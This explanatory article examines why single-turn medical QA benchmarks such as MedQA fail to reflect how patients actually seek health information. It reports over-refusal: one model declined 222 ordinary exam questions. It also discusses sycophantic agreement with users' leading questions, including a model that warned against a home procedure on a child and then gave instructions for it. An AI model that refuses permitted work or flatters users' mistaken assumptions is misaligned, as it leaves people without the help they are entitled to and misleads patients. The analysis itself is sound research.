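# Why single-turn medical question-answering benchmarks fail to capture how patients seek information

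## What medical question sets contain and how they are scored

Medical question-answering benchmarks are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. Researchers use them to compare the medical knowledge and reasoning of language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The best-known sets are single-turn, meaning that the model gets one message and gives one reply. High scores on them have been cited as evidence that language models are ready for use in medicine. People already ask the same models about their symptoms and prescriptions, but their messages look little like test questions.

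*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a benchmark of licensing-exam questions. In a typical question from the paper, a 27-year-old man comes to urgent care after three days of pain on urinating. He has type 1 diabetes, his mother has rheumatoid arthritis, and he uses condoms with his girlfriend but had unprotected sex once on a trip to Cancún. The question also lists his temperature, blood pressure and pulse, his physical examination findings, a urine test showing white blood cells, and a culture that grew nothing. The candidate must pick the most likely cause from four options: the bacteria that cause chlamydia (the correct answer), tuberculosis and syphilis, and the autoimmune disease lupus.

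Suppose someone at home with a similar complaint writes to a chatbot and mentions only a constant need to pee, a stinging feeling and cloudy urine.

The examiner who wrote the question about the man from Cancún already knew the answer and chose which facts to include. Somebody has already taken the man's history, examined him and run the laboratory tests. The question contains every fact needed to answer it, along with one or two misleading details (the mother's arthritis presumably makes lupus look a little more likely). In the other case, the patient decided what to report, based on what a person can feel and see. The message gives no age, sex or temperature, and the patient may not know which of those matter.

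The exam also sets a specific task, which is to name a cause by choosing the one correct letter. The person at home has not asked anything yet, and might want a diagnosis, something from the pharmacy, or only to know whether the problem can wait until Monday. A good reply to their message could well be a question about, say, fever, back pain or pregnancy. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) had 13,917 people describe their own symptoms to an experimental Google agent inside the Fitbit app, and set four of the agent's five versions to ask questions that would draw out more information.

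A vignette is a short written description of an invented or adapted patient case, like the one about the man from Cancún. *To Generate or to Retrieve?* (2024) includes another, about a 23-year-old woman who has burning on urination, a normal temperature and no tenderness over the kidneys. The first line states that she is 22 weeks pregnant. The four options are antibiotics, including doxycycline, which doctors generally avoid in pregnancy, and nitrofurantoin, the correct answer. A real patient who did not think to mention her pregnancy would leave out a fact that affects the choice of drug. The paper's prompt also told the model to pick one option without explaining the choice, so only the letter could be graded.

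### Three sets with an answer key

Both of those vignettes are exam-style questions, which are usually multiple-choice and include the facts needed to answer them. For MedQA, Jin and colleagues gathered 61,097 such questions from medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, using both real papers and mock tests that were free online. The English part, from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), has 12,723 questions. A random tenth of these (1,273) forms the test set, and a "MedQA score" usually means the percentage of test-set questions answered correctly.

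The US questions average about 117 words. Of 100 that the team sampled, 98 were vignettes that described a patient and then asked for something like a diagnosis, a treatment or the next test. In the sample from mainland China, only 25 were, and the rest tested a single piece of knowledge. To comply with fair-use law, the team deleted one wrong option from every US question, leaving four, so random guessing scores about 25%. The score is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. A model gets no credit for sound reasoning that leads to a wrong choice, and choosing a harmless wrong drug lowers its score as much as choosing a dangerous one.

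*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) contains 193,155 four-option questions across 21 subjects. They come from AIIMS PG and NEET PG, two Indian entrance exams in which medical graduates compete for postgraduate places, and from mock tests on websites and in books. The questions average about 13 words and often describe no patient. In one, the candidate must pick the ultrasound finding most strongly associated with an abnormal number of chromosomes in a fetus. Pal and colleagues removed questions that depended on images or tables, and used a list of words such as "graph", "map" and "India" to find others that a model could not answer from the text alone.

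They also split the collection by exam, so that models train on mock tests while the 6,150-question test set uses real AIIMS papers, with near-duplicates removed. Scoring is again by accuracy. The best system they tried got 47%, against about 90% for the top human candidates. The answers to the official test set are not public, so researchers must submit to a leaderboard to get a score on it. For this reason, *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), which compares fourteen recent models, used 1,000 questions from the validation set instead, as an earlier evaluation had. Two reported MedMCQA scores may therefore be based on different questions.

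PubMedQA, which often appears beside these two, takes its questions from the titles of research articles, although Munnangi and Savage (2026), in *THREADMED-QA*, at one point list it among sets that come from medical examinations. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019), in *PubMedQA*, noticed that about 760,000 articles in the PubMed database have a question as their title, and that more than half of these questions can be answered yes, no or maybe. One such title concerns whether statins before heart bypass surgery reduce irregular heartbeat afterwards. The model receives the question and the article's abstract without its conclusion, and must answer yes, no or maybe.

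Two medical-degree candidates labelled 1,000 of these items. One could read the conclusion and the other could not. They talked through their disagreements and dropped any item that they could not settle. Half of the 1,000 serve as the test set. Because 55.2% of the answers are "yes", a program that always said yes would score about 55%, and so Jin and colleagues report a second measure next to accuracy. For each of the three answers they compute

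F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of the model's "maybe" replies (for instance) that are right, and recall is the share of the true "maybe" items that it finds. The mean of the three values, called macro-F1, gives "maybe" the same weight as "yes", although only 11% of the items carry that label. A single human, working without the conclusion, reached 78.0% accuracy, and the best early model 68.1%. What the test captures is whether a reader can infer a study's conclusion from its results, and in a sample of 200 items 96.5% required reasoning about numbers. That is a real skill, though a remote one from anything that a person with cloudy urine needs.

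### Questions from the public

A consumer question set is a test set of questions written by members of the public or in the style they use. Four such sets come up repeatedly in research on medical language models.

LiveQA-Med began as a task at TREC 2017, a text-retrieval competition. It uses questions that people had sent to the US National Library of Medicine, 634 for development and 104 for testing. The organisers collected reference answers by hand from trusted sources such as the National Institutes of Health website. One person asked whether second-hand smoke could cause early AMD, an eye disease. The reference answer gives the raised risk for smokers and explains what smoking does to the retina, but does not mention second-hand smoke.

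MedicationQA has 674 questions about medicines. One is "how does valuem affect the brain?" Its reference answer comes from the clinical pharmacology section of the drug's official label, which lists "anxiolytic, sedative, muscle-relaxant, anticonvulsant and amnestic effects". The answer is accurate but probably hard for the person who asked to understand.

Both examples appear in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022), the Google paper that added a third set, HealthSearchQA. The team typed the names of conditions and symptoms into a search engine and collected the common questions it showed to anyone who entered those terms. This gave 3,375 questions, such as "Is blood in phlegm serious?", with no reference answers. The questions use common wording, but none is a message from a particular patient. The question about phlegm, for example, doesn't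 include the person's age, how much blood there was, or how long it had been appearing.

MedRedQA consists of posts from public forums where people write to physicians, often with a detailed medical history. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,099 posts in the test portion. Of the four sets, MedRedQA comes closest to a patient trying to explain what is wrong, but the model must still answer each post in a single reply. These sets change who writes the question but mostly keep the same form of exchange. Rajkomar and colleagues classed 91.9% of the queries across six consumer benchmarks as single-turn.

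### Why the consumer answers needed raters

Singhal and colleagues combined exam questions and consumer questions in a collection named MultiMedQA. It contains MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA, the medical and biological parts of MMLU (a general exam collection), LiveQA-Med, MedicationQA and HealthSearchQA. They tested versions of Google's PaLM model on all of it and graded the answers to exam and consumer questions quite differently.

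Scoring multiple-choice questions requires only an answer key. A program can check whether the model's letter matches the stored one, and two people who run the same check will get the same score. This method doesn't work for open-ended questions such as "Is blood in phlegm serious?" A good answer can take many forms, and an answer that begins well can still leave out the one symptom that should send the reader to hospital.

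LiveQA-Med and MedicationQA had reference answers, but the team decided against using them. The answers came from inconsistent sources, often automated tools or people without clinical training, such as librarians, and nobody had written them as a standard for long replies. The usual automatic measures, such as BLEU, count the word sequences a reply shares with a reference text, which the team thought too crude when a reader's safety was at stake.

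Nine clinicians in Britain, the United States and India rated the answers along twelve axes, including agreement with scientific consensus, the extent and likelihood of harm, missing content and possible bias. For comparison, the pool also included other clinicians' answers to some of the same questions. Five people in India without medical training judged how helpful each answer was and whether it met the intent behind the question. They had to guess the intent because the person who had asked the question was not there to explain it.

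Two models with nearly the same MedQA score differed by about 30 percentage points in the share of their consumer answers that clinicians found in line with scientific consensus. Flan-PaLM set a new record on MedQA with 67.6%, but only 61.9% of its consumer answers were in line with consensus. The team then tuned the model on a small number of example answers from clinicians and called the result Med-PaLM. The share rose to 92.6%, compared with 92.9% for answers that clinicians had written. The share of answers that might lead to harm fell from 29.7% to 5.8%. Med-PaLM scored 67.2% on MedQA, according to *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023), the paper on its successor.

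The ratings also have weaknesses. Only one clinician rated each answer in the main round, and the raters judged the text alone, imagining what a reader might do with it. Physicians later compared pairs of answers to 1,066 consumer questions and preferred those from the successor model, Med-PaLM 2, to those written by physicians on eight of nine axes. By 2023, a model could do very well at writing a single reply to a single written question.

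Because clinicians' time is expensive, software now does much of this grading. A rubric is a written list of criteria, each worth points, for grading a free-text reply. A model judge is a language model that does the grading. Munnangi and Savage use a compact scheme with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. A reply earns the full point only if its explanation, next steps, safety warnings and level of urgency all match what a physician wrote, and it contains no factual error. A reply with one shortfall, such as a missing warning, gets half a point. A reply gets zero if it contains a factual error that could harm the patient, or if its level of urgency is dangerously lower or higher than the physician's. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, also combines rubrics with a model judge.

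In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) object that an evaluation graded by a model is only as reliable as that model. They score everything against fixed answer keys, which makes their results easier to reproduce. But a fixed key requires a question with a short, settled answer, and many patients' messages do not have one.

### MedQA scores from 2020 to 2026

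The record on MedQA went from little better than guessing to nearly perfect in about six years.

| Published | System | MedQA, % correct | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | BioBERT-Large, with textbook search | 36.7 | Jin and colleagues |
| December 2022 | Flan-PaLM | 67.6 | Singhal and colleagues |
| May 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | 86.5 | Singhal and colleagues |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.0 | Okonkwo and colleagues |
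| July 2026 | GPT-5 | 96.0 | Okonkwo and colleagues |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 96.6 of questions answered, 79.7 of all questions | Okonkwo and colleagues |
| November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus | 94.7 | Nananukul and Kejriwal |

The early scores are now outdated, but they caused excitement because models crossed the real exam's pass mark of around 60% within a few months at the turn of 2023. *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, 2023) tested the original ChatGPT on 350 sample questions from 2022, which were newer than anything in MedQA and had five options instead of four. ChatGPT scored at or near the pass mark on all three parts of the exam. Many similar tests followed in other countries. *Performance of large language models in medical licensing examinations* (Nouri, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2025) pooled 36 of them from 2023 and 2024 and found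 an average accuracy of 72%, with GPT-4 at 81% and GPT-3.5 at 60%. By November 2026, the weakest of the fourteen models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested, several of which were small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware, scored 67.5% on MedQA.

The two figures for Claude Fable 5 come from one set of replies. The model refused 222 of the 1,273 questions, mostly basic-science items from the first part of the exam. It ranks last of the four models that Okonkwo and colleagues compared if refusals count as wrong answers, and first if they are excluded. Most of the 258 questions it missed were not hard, since 215 of them were answered correctly by all three other models. Kung and colleagues had met the same problem with ChatGPT. On the first part of the exam, in the plain multiple-choice format, its accuracy was 55.8% with indeterminate replies excluded and 36.1% with them included. A MedQA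 percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows how non-answers were scored.

The highest-scoring models now differ very little on MedQA. Each question is worth 0.08 of a percentage point, so GPT-5 leads Claude Opus 4.8 by about 13 questions. The 95% confidence intervals, which show how far a score might move with a different sample of similar questions, run from 94.8 to 96.9 for GPT-5 and from 93.6 to 96.0 for Opus 4.8, and they overlap. Because both models answered the same questions, a question-by-question comparison might still detect a difference, but 13 exam questions would be a weak reason to prefer one model. MedQA's questions date from between 2009 and 2020, and Kung and colleagues considered some of their content out of date by 2023, so some of the remaining errors may reflect problems with the questions rather than the models.

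Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that such sets can no longer be used to distinguish between leading models, and they add a harder one, MedXpertQA, with 2,450 questions at specialist board exam level. The same four models' scores are more spread out on this set, ranging from 50.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 66.1% for Fable 5, counting only the questions Fable 5 answered.

Models have not reached the maximum score on MedMCQA or PubMedQA either. The best scores that Nananukul and Kejriwal report are 83.8% and 81.6%, respectively. The MedMCQA score is well above Flan-PaLM's 57.6% in 2022, but the PubMedQA score is only slightly above Flan-PaLM's 79.0%. PubMedQA's labels probably explain the small gain. A careful human who read the same abstracts agreed with the labels only 78% of the time, so models may have little room to improve.

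## The inference from an exam score to fitness for patients

Someone who decides that a model can safely advise patients because it scored 95% on MedQA is making several inferences. People do reason this way. Deborah Raji, who studies AI evaluation at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* that much of the optimism about medical AI was based on exam scores, and that hospitals and companies are now acting on that optimism.

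Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for traits that nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence and depression. Medical competence is another such trait. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that a high score on a test with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading.

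Validity also depends on what someone wants to do with the score. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) quotes the American professional standards for testing, which define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. A MedQA score might therefore be good evidence that a model knows a lot of medicine but poor evidence that it should talk to patients.

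Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, set out a practical way to check. Whoever wants to use a score writes down every inference that leads from the candidate's performance to the final decision, along with the assumptions behind it, and then looks for evidence for each. On Kane's account, a use that relies on a doubtful inference is not valid. For MedQA, the argument goes roughly like this:

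1. The model chose the correct option for 95% of the questions in the test set.
2. It would do about as well on other questions of the same kind.
3. It can apply the same knowledge to real cases.
4. It can do so when the only account of the case comes from the patient, in the patient's own words.
5. It can therefore safely advise patients.

Step 1 only requires counting, apart from deciding how to treat refusals. Step 2 is also fairly well supported. In its guide to writing medical exam questions, NBME (2021), the American board that co-sponsors the USMLE, recommends at least 100 questions for a reproducible score, and the MedQA test set is more than ten times that size. The main worry is that models may have seen the questions before. *MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) notes that test questions can turn up in training text, which inflates scores, and MedQA's questions came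 from free websites. Memory is probably not the whole explanation, since the original ChatGPT came close to the pass mark on questions newer than any in MedQA. But step 2 only covers questions "of the same kind", and leading models do much worse on the specialist-level questions of MedXpertQA.

### From exam questions to hospital notes

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, tested step 3 with records from a large academic medical centre. The correct answer to a MedQA question is often a drug or a diagnosis. For each such question, the team looked for ten progress notes in which a physician had written the same drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan". They then compared each model's accuracy on the exam questions with its accuracy on the matched cases. They also calculated

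α = P(correct on a real case | correct on the matching MedQA question),

which would be close to 1 if a right answer in the exam guaranteed a right answer in the clinic.

| Model | MedQA accuracy | Accuracy on real cases | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
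| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

Llama 3 ranked sixth of seven models on MedQA but first on the real cases, while GPT-4 dropped from second to sixth. Choosing a model by its exam score would therefore have led to a poor choice for the real cases.

Alaa and colleagues conclude that a correct exam answer does not strongly predict a correct decision in similar cases, because α is only a little higher than a model's overall accuracy on those cases. But their figures suggest that the exam answer did carry some information about most of the models. If every question had the same number of matched cases, we can calculate a model's accuracy on cases whose exam question it got wrong. For GPT-4 it is about 26%, barely below the 29% on cases whose exam question it got right. The gap is wider for Llama 3 (about 39% and 56%) and Orpomed (about 11% and 38%). Six of the seven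 models were still wrong more than half the time on cases whose exam question they had got right.

These numbers should be treated with care, because GPT-4 often gave no answer when reading real notes and all the models are now old. The team accepts that its matching may be a poor guide to clinical similarity, since two patients on the same drug may have quite different problems. The real notes came without a list of options and mentioned many more medical concepts than the exam questions did, many of them irrelevant to the decision. MedQA also focuses more on diagnosis than treatment.

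More recent comparisons also show models scoring lower on clinical tasks than on exams. According to Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026), top models can score about 92 on medical exams but only 44.8% on BRIDGE, a benchmark that Mass General Brigham built from health records, case reports and consultations. Chouayfati and colleagues cite a review of 39 clinical benchmarks in which models reached up to 90% on knowledge questions and roughly 45% on practice-based diagnostic tasks. The scores in each comparison come from different tasks with different marking, so the drop does not measure how much ability a model loses outside the exam, but it does make it hard to assume that a model will do as well in practice as it does on the exam.

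### The work that the question writer has done

Doctors still write hospital notes, but step 4 removes the doctor, along with much of the work that is already done in an exam question.

The NBME guide describes that work. A question should include all the relevant facts in a set order: age and sex, place of care, symptoms, duration, history, physical findings, test results. The MedQA question about the man back from Cancún follows this order closely. Patients in exam questions should ideally tell the truth. If there is doubt about how much someone drinks, the writer should state the doctor's interpretation (for example, that the patient's account is contradictory) rather than leave the candidate to judge. Writers may take ideas from real patients but should not follow them too closely, because real cases often have atypical features that would confuse people. These rules are sensible for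 a fair exam, but they also remove much of what makes a patient's message difficult.

Someone has also put the facts into medical language. The guide gives three versions of a USMLE question about nephrotic syndrome, in which the kidneys leak protein, and reports how candidates did on each. All three have the same five options and the same answer.

The plainest version names the syndrome and asks for its most likely cause in children. Among the weakest fifth of candidates, 90% answered correctly. Another version describes a two-year-old boy who has had swelling for a week, gives his laboratory results, and states that he has "ascites", meaning fluid in the abdomen. On this version, 82% of the weakest fifth answered correctly. In the longest version, the boy has swollen eyes and ankles and a distended abdomen with "a positive fluid wave", and the candidate has to work out that this means ascites.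 On this version, 66% of the weakest fifth answered correctly.

The strongest fifth scored 98% or 99% on all three versions, so a very capable model might not lose any points either. But even the longest version is very different from a parent's message about a toddler whose eyes look puffy in the morning.

Doctors call the work of getting from such a message to a usable description "taking a history". In *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis* (1975), Hampton, Harrison and colleagues tried to measure how much it contributes to diagnosis. Physicians at a general outpatient clinic wrote down the family doctor's diagnosis from the referral letter. They then took the patient's history and recorded up to three possible diagnoses, with a confidence score for each, and did the same again after the physical examination. Two months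 later, the team compared these diagnoses with the final one.

In 66 of 80 new patients, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history agreed with the final diagnosis. The physical examination helped in only seven patients, and laboratory tests in another seven. A similar Indian study, *A study on relative contributions of the history, physical examination and investigations* (2000), found that the history led to the diagnosis in 77 of 98 patients.

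The figure of 66 is easy to overinterpret. A family doctor had already seen every one of these patients, and in 37 of the 80 cases the clinic did not change the family doctor's diagnosis. The team had excluded 40 people referred for high blood pressure because a physical measurement had already settled their diagnosis. The remaining patients were not urgent cases, and Hampton and colleagues warn that physical signs may matter far more in an emergency. The physicians were also less accurate at predicting what would happen to the patient next. After taking the history, they were right in 60 of 80 cases. That figure may matter more to someone deciding whether to go to hospital tonight.

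If, as Hampton's result suggests, words alone can settle most outpatient diagnoses, then a chatbot's inability to examine patients does not rule it out. But the patients in Hampton's study were answering a physician's questions. An exam question supplies those answers without the candidate having to ask for them, so a MedQA score contains almost no evidence about how well a model questions patients, which is how the physicians in Hampton's clinic reached most of their diagnoses.

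Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) also test models on vague opening messages in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*. They call the distance between a patient's first words and a usable clinical problem the "preformulation gap", and argue that anyone who uses scores on ready-made cases to justify putting a model in front of patients is making a claim about this earlier stage, which the test did not cover.

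### Why patients leave things out

Long before chatbots existed, librarians and information scientists had reasons to doubt that patients could close the gap by writing better messages.

Taylor (1968), in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, interviewed librarians and information specialists about how they worked out what people wanted. Taylor describes four levels of need. A "visceral" need may be no more than a vague dissatisfaction. It becomes "conscious" when the person has a rambling mental description of the problem, and "formalized" when they can state it clearly. The "compromised" need is the question they put to the system, reshaped to suit what they think the system can deliver. Someone whose urine is cloudy and stings might end up typing "how much cranberry juice per day", and a chatbot could answer that question perfectly but still miss an infection.

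Taylor writes that inquirers "seldom ask at first for what they want." One person wanted to check whether a certain place existed, and the request turned into a search for information on rat repellents. A good librarian worked backwards from the question, mostly by finding out why the person was asking.

Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982), in *ASK for Information Retrieval*, turned this observation into a hypothesis about search systems. A person looks for information after noticing an "anomalous state of knowledge", a gap or inconsistency in what they know about some problem. They generally cannot specify what would fix it, because that is what they do not know. Most search systems of the time nevertheless treated the request as a description of the ideal answer and looked for the document that best matched it. Belkin and colleagues studied 35 people and found only two whose needs seemed to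 suit this approach. They concluded that a system should work through repeated exchanges with its user.

The same reasoning applies to symptoms. Whether recent travel, a missed period or a new medicine is relevant depends on what might be wrong, and patients seek help partly because they don't know that. Patients who are asked to include all the relevant facts therefore have to do part of the diagnosis.

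Neither work studied patients, though, and Taylor relied on librarians' accounts of their own practice, with no counts. Some health questions are also nearly complete as asked, such as whether two named medicines are safe together, and for these a single-turn test is a reasonable imitation of real use. Unlike a 1982 search engine, a language model can also reply to a vague message with a question, but MedQA cannot measure whether it does so or whether it asks the right one.

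### What a student brings besides the score

Licensing boards draw much the same inference about people, and few patients object. Boards let candidates who pass a written exam continue towards practising medicine, even though the exam questions also gave those candidates the relevant patient details.

The board also has evidence from a medical student's years of training, part of it with patients, during which teachers could watch, correct and if necessary fail the student. The exam only has to cover what that training leaves uncertain, mainly whether the student knows enough. NBME likewise describes the purpose of the USMLE as assessing the knowledge necessary for practising medicine.

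Human abilities also tend to occur together. Someone who can reason through a long case description can almost certainly notice that a patient has avoided a question, so the written exam doesn't need to test that. Alaa and colleagues compare the USMLE to the SAT, which is only a proxy for how a student will do at college. Examiners refined the medical exam over decades by observing how people performed, and researchers have checked USMLE scores against doctors' later professional success, but none of that work was about language models. A model may have enough knowledge to pass but lack an ability that we can expect every human who passes to have.

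The United States also used to test directly how medical students dealt with patients. From 2004, students had to pass Step 2 Clinical Skills, in which they examined and diagnosed actors posing as patients, according to the Texas Medical Association's article *USMLE Step 2 Clinical Skills Exam Eliminated*. The organisers suspended the exam in March 2020 because of Covid-19. They hoped to bring back a better, online version within 12 to 18 months, but gave up in January 2021.

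In a podcast about the decision, USMLE (2021) officials said no single factor explained it. They mentioned the pandemic, the cost and doubts about the exam's value. Students had long complained about the fee and having to travel to one of only six cities. An online exam brought problems with connections, supervision and equal access.

The official notice from USMLE (2021) on the end of the Step 2 Clinical Skills exam calls standardised assessments of both knowledge and clinical skills important for licensing decisions. It describes the computer-based cases and communication questions in the remaining exams as "not a replacement" for the old one, so the organisers were not conceding that written tests are enough. One student who welcomed the change argued instead, in Mitchell's (2021) *Sponsors End USMLE Step 2 Clinical Skills Exam*, that medical schools already tested students adequately.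 Graduates of foreign schools still had to show their clinical and communication skills by other routes.

When the United States dropped a national test of how medical students deal with patients, it relied on their schools, which continued to train and observe them. A model's MedQA score comes with no similar record of observed work with patients. A developer could create one by testing the model in conversations and then under supervision with patients, but that would be new evidence, and the exam score would add little to it.

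Step 5 would still be unsettled even if a model were excellent at taking a history. Safety depends on which mistakes a model makes, but a MedQA score reflects only how many it makes. Safety also depends on whether people understand the advice and act on it. In a randomised study that Hua and colleagues cite, models working alone identified the right condition far more often than members of the public who used them. Deciding whether to offer the model to patients also involves comparing it with what they would otherwise do, such as see a doctor, use a search engine or wait.

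### The case for keeping exams

Some critics of exam benchmarks also offer a reasonable defence of them, which is that medical knowledge is necessary for advising patients, though not sufficient. If a model lacks the information that doctors generally avoid doxycycline in pregnancy, it may give dangerous advice however well it handles the conversation. If a model must score well to be fit for patients, a low score shows that it is unfit, and a developer can find this out before any patient is involved.

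A low score can rule a model out only if it reflects missing knowledge. Most of the marks Claude Fable 5 lost on MedQA, for example, were for refusing to answer. Refusing may be a serious fault in a medical adviser, but it is different from ignorance. Llama 3's performance on the hospital notes suggests that small differences in score can't rule a model out either.

The test also rules out fewer models than it used to. All fourteen recent models that Nananukul and Kejriwal compared scored above the real exam's pass mark. MedQA can still identify a badly trained small model, or one that has lost knowledge during later training. But nearly every model that a company would seriously consider now passes.

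The other part of the defence is convenience. Raji calls medical exams the "lowest hanging fruit" because they are so easy to compile, download and run. Raji means this as a criticism, but the convenience is valuable because anyone with access to a model can rerun the test and check a developer's figure against the same answer key. Alaa and colleagues, who found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models used exam-based benchmarks, expect benchmarks to remain the easiest way to compare new models. Measuring a model's effect on care usually means building it into a health system, which most researchers cannot do. Simulated conversations require fewer resources, but someone still has to construct them and validate them as carefully as an exam.

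They propose keeping public benchmarks and testing how well each one predicts performance on real cases. Hospitals would run the comparison with their own records and publish only the results, so that no patient data left the building. Researchers could then rank the benchmarks, and developers could choose those that predict performance well in the kind of hospital where they want to work.

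## What people ask chatbots, compared with what the question sets ask

To study the health questions that people type to chatbots at home, researchers need usage logs, which are the stored conversations between a chatbot and its users. A hospital can check a benchmark against its own records, but those contain doctors' notes rather than these messages. Few outsiders see usage logs, because health conversations are very private. Since 2025, however, researchers have published counts from several logs, which give a fair idea of what people ask and how they word it.

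### What people want from a health chatbot

The largest of these logs is Microsoft's. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Copilot, the company's chatbot, from January 2026. No researcher read them. Software removed names, phone numbers and other identifying details, and a language model wrote a short English summary of each conversation. A model then sorted the conversations by purpose into twelve categories, which the team calls intents. Clinical scientists labelled a sample by hand and largely agreed with the model, though the paper gives no figure for the agreement.

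General information, such as how a medicine works or what causes a disease, was the largest category at 40.7%. Questions about symptoms and test results made up 10.9%, and questions about conditions, medicines and ongoing care another 8.0%. Together, these two categories are the basis for the paper's headline finding that nearly one in five conversations concerned personal symptoms or conditions. People also wanted help with research or coursework (11.6%), medical forms and letters (9.8%), fitness and diet (9.0%), stress and other emotional problems (3.9%), finding care (3.1%) and insurance (2.7%).

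MedQA covers only a narrow part of this range because its questions come from medical licensing exams. Those exams don't test whether a candidate can explain why an insurer rejected a claim, but OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users send nearly 2 million messages a week about health insurance.

The figure of one in five is probably too low, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues treat their count of personal questions as a minimum. Someone who types "what are the side effects of metformin" may be curious about the diabetes drug or may have just started taking it. When a conversation did not make this clear, the classifier chose the general category.

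In about one in seven of the conversations about symptoms or conditions, the user asked on behalf of someone else, such as a child, parent or partner. A mother can describe her son's rash but not how much it itches, and a man asking about his father's dizziness may not know which tablets his father takes.

Questions about symptoms and emotional problems were more common in the evening and at night. OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations in ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours. Advice to see a doctor is less useful at two in the morning, when the person mainly needs to know whether to wait until the clinic opens.

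The Copilot figures come from one product in one month, January, when people make resolutions about diet and exercise. The sample excludes business and school accounts and covers users worldwide, with about 22% of conversations from the United States and 45% in English. Symptoms were the second most common subject on phones, while people did much more coursework and paperwork on desktop computers. A company building a phone app should expect a larger share of symptom questions than in the overall figures.

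*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) applied the same twelve intents to ChatGPT conversations. The researchers paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their full ChatGPT histories, and found 15,555 health conversations among 202,590 in total. General information was again the largest category in every country, from 28.3% in Brazil to 48.9% in Nigeria. Symptoms and conditions together made up roughly a third, well above the one in five for Copilot. In Nigeria, 11% of health conversations by women were about someone who depended on them, compared with 1% of those by men, while in India the figure was 3% for both.

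The donors were workers on an online task platform who were willing to share their histories for money, and few were over 35. A language model assigned the intents here too, and one of the researchers agreed with it on 82 of 100 messages. (The pair also had a model rate the safety of ChatGPT's replies, and roughly one in five conversations received a high-risk rating.)

### How people put their questions

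*What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) analyses users' original messages, whereas Microsoft's summaries do not preserve anyone's wording. The team started with two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat-1M and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and removed everything toxic or not in English. They then used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and some manual checks to remove conversations that were not about health, along with fiction, sexual content and requests for academic essays. The resulting dataset, HealthChat-11K, has about 11,000 conversations containing 25,000 user messages. Gemini labelled each message using a scheme the team had designed with two clinicians.

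The average message has 24 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 18 English words, while a US question in MedQA averages about 117 words. In one example message, the user lists dizziness, a runny nose, being unable to breathe, boredom and a lack of appetite, and asks what is wrong. An examiner would probably have left out the boredom and would certainly have given more detail about the breathing, since being unable to breathe could mean a blocked nose or an emergency.

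Users often leave out facts and mention them later. One person asked how to lower the result of a blood test, and only afterwards mentioned that a clinician had said the result was genetic and nothing could be done about it. Paruchuri and colleagues describe several such cases but do not estimate how common they are. Estimating this would be difficult, because a reader of the log can spot a missing fact only if the user supplies it in a later message.

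People rarely showed much feeling towards the chatbot. Positive reactions appeared in 1.23% of conversations, and disagreement or negative reactions in 1.99%, usually just before the conversation ended. These figures do not show that typical users are openly distressed, but mental health was one of the most common subjects, and a very worried person may still ask a short, unemotional question.

Leading questions, in which the user proposes an answer, were much more common. For example, a user might ask whether a particular drug will work for their condition instead of asking which drug would be best. Leading questions made up about 23% of the messages that asked for treatment advice, and appeared in about a third of the conversations with at least one request for such advice. Paruchuri and colleagues worry about them because language models tend to agree with their users, a fault known as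 sycophancy.

Many leading questions are harmless, since the proposed drug may well be the right one. Two clinicians read 75 of them to check whether the proposed treatment was appropriate. One judged it inappropriate in 26 cases and the other in 28, but both did so in only 18, or 24% of the sample. Several users asked what dose to take of a herb or supplement that was not an accepted treatment. One user wanted to carry out a procedure on their child at home, and the model replied that only professionals should do it but then gave instructions.

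Multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model can correct a patient's mistaken assumption. The correct treatment is always among the options, and the patient hasn't said which one they are hoping for. But when a person asks what dose of a useless herb to take, no dose is correct, and a good answer has to tell them that the herb doesn't work.

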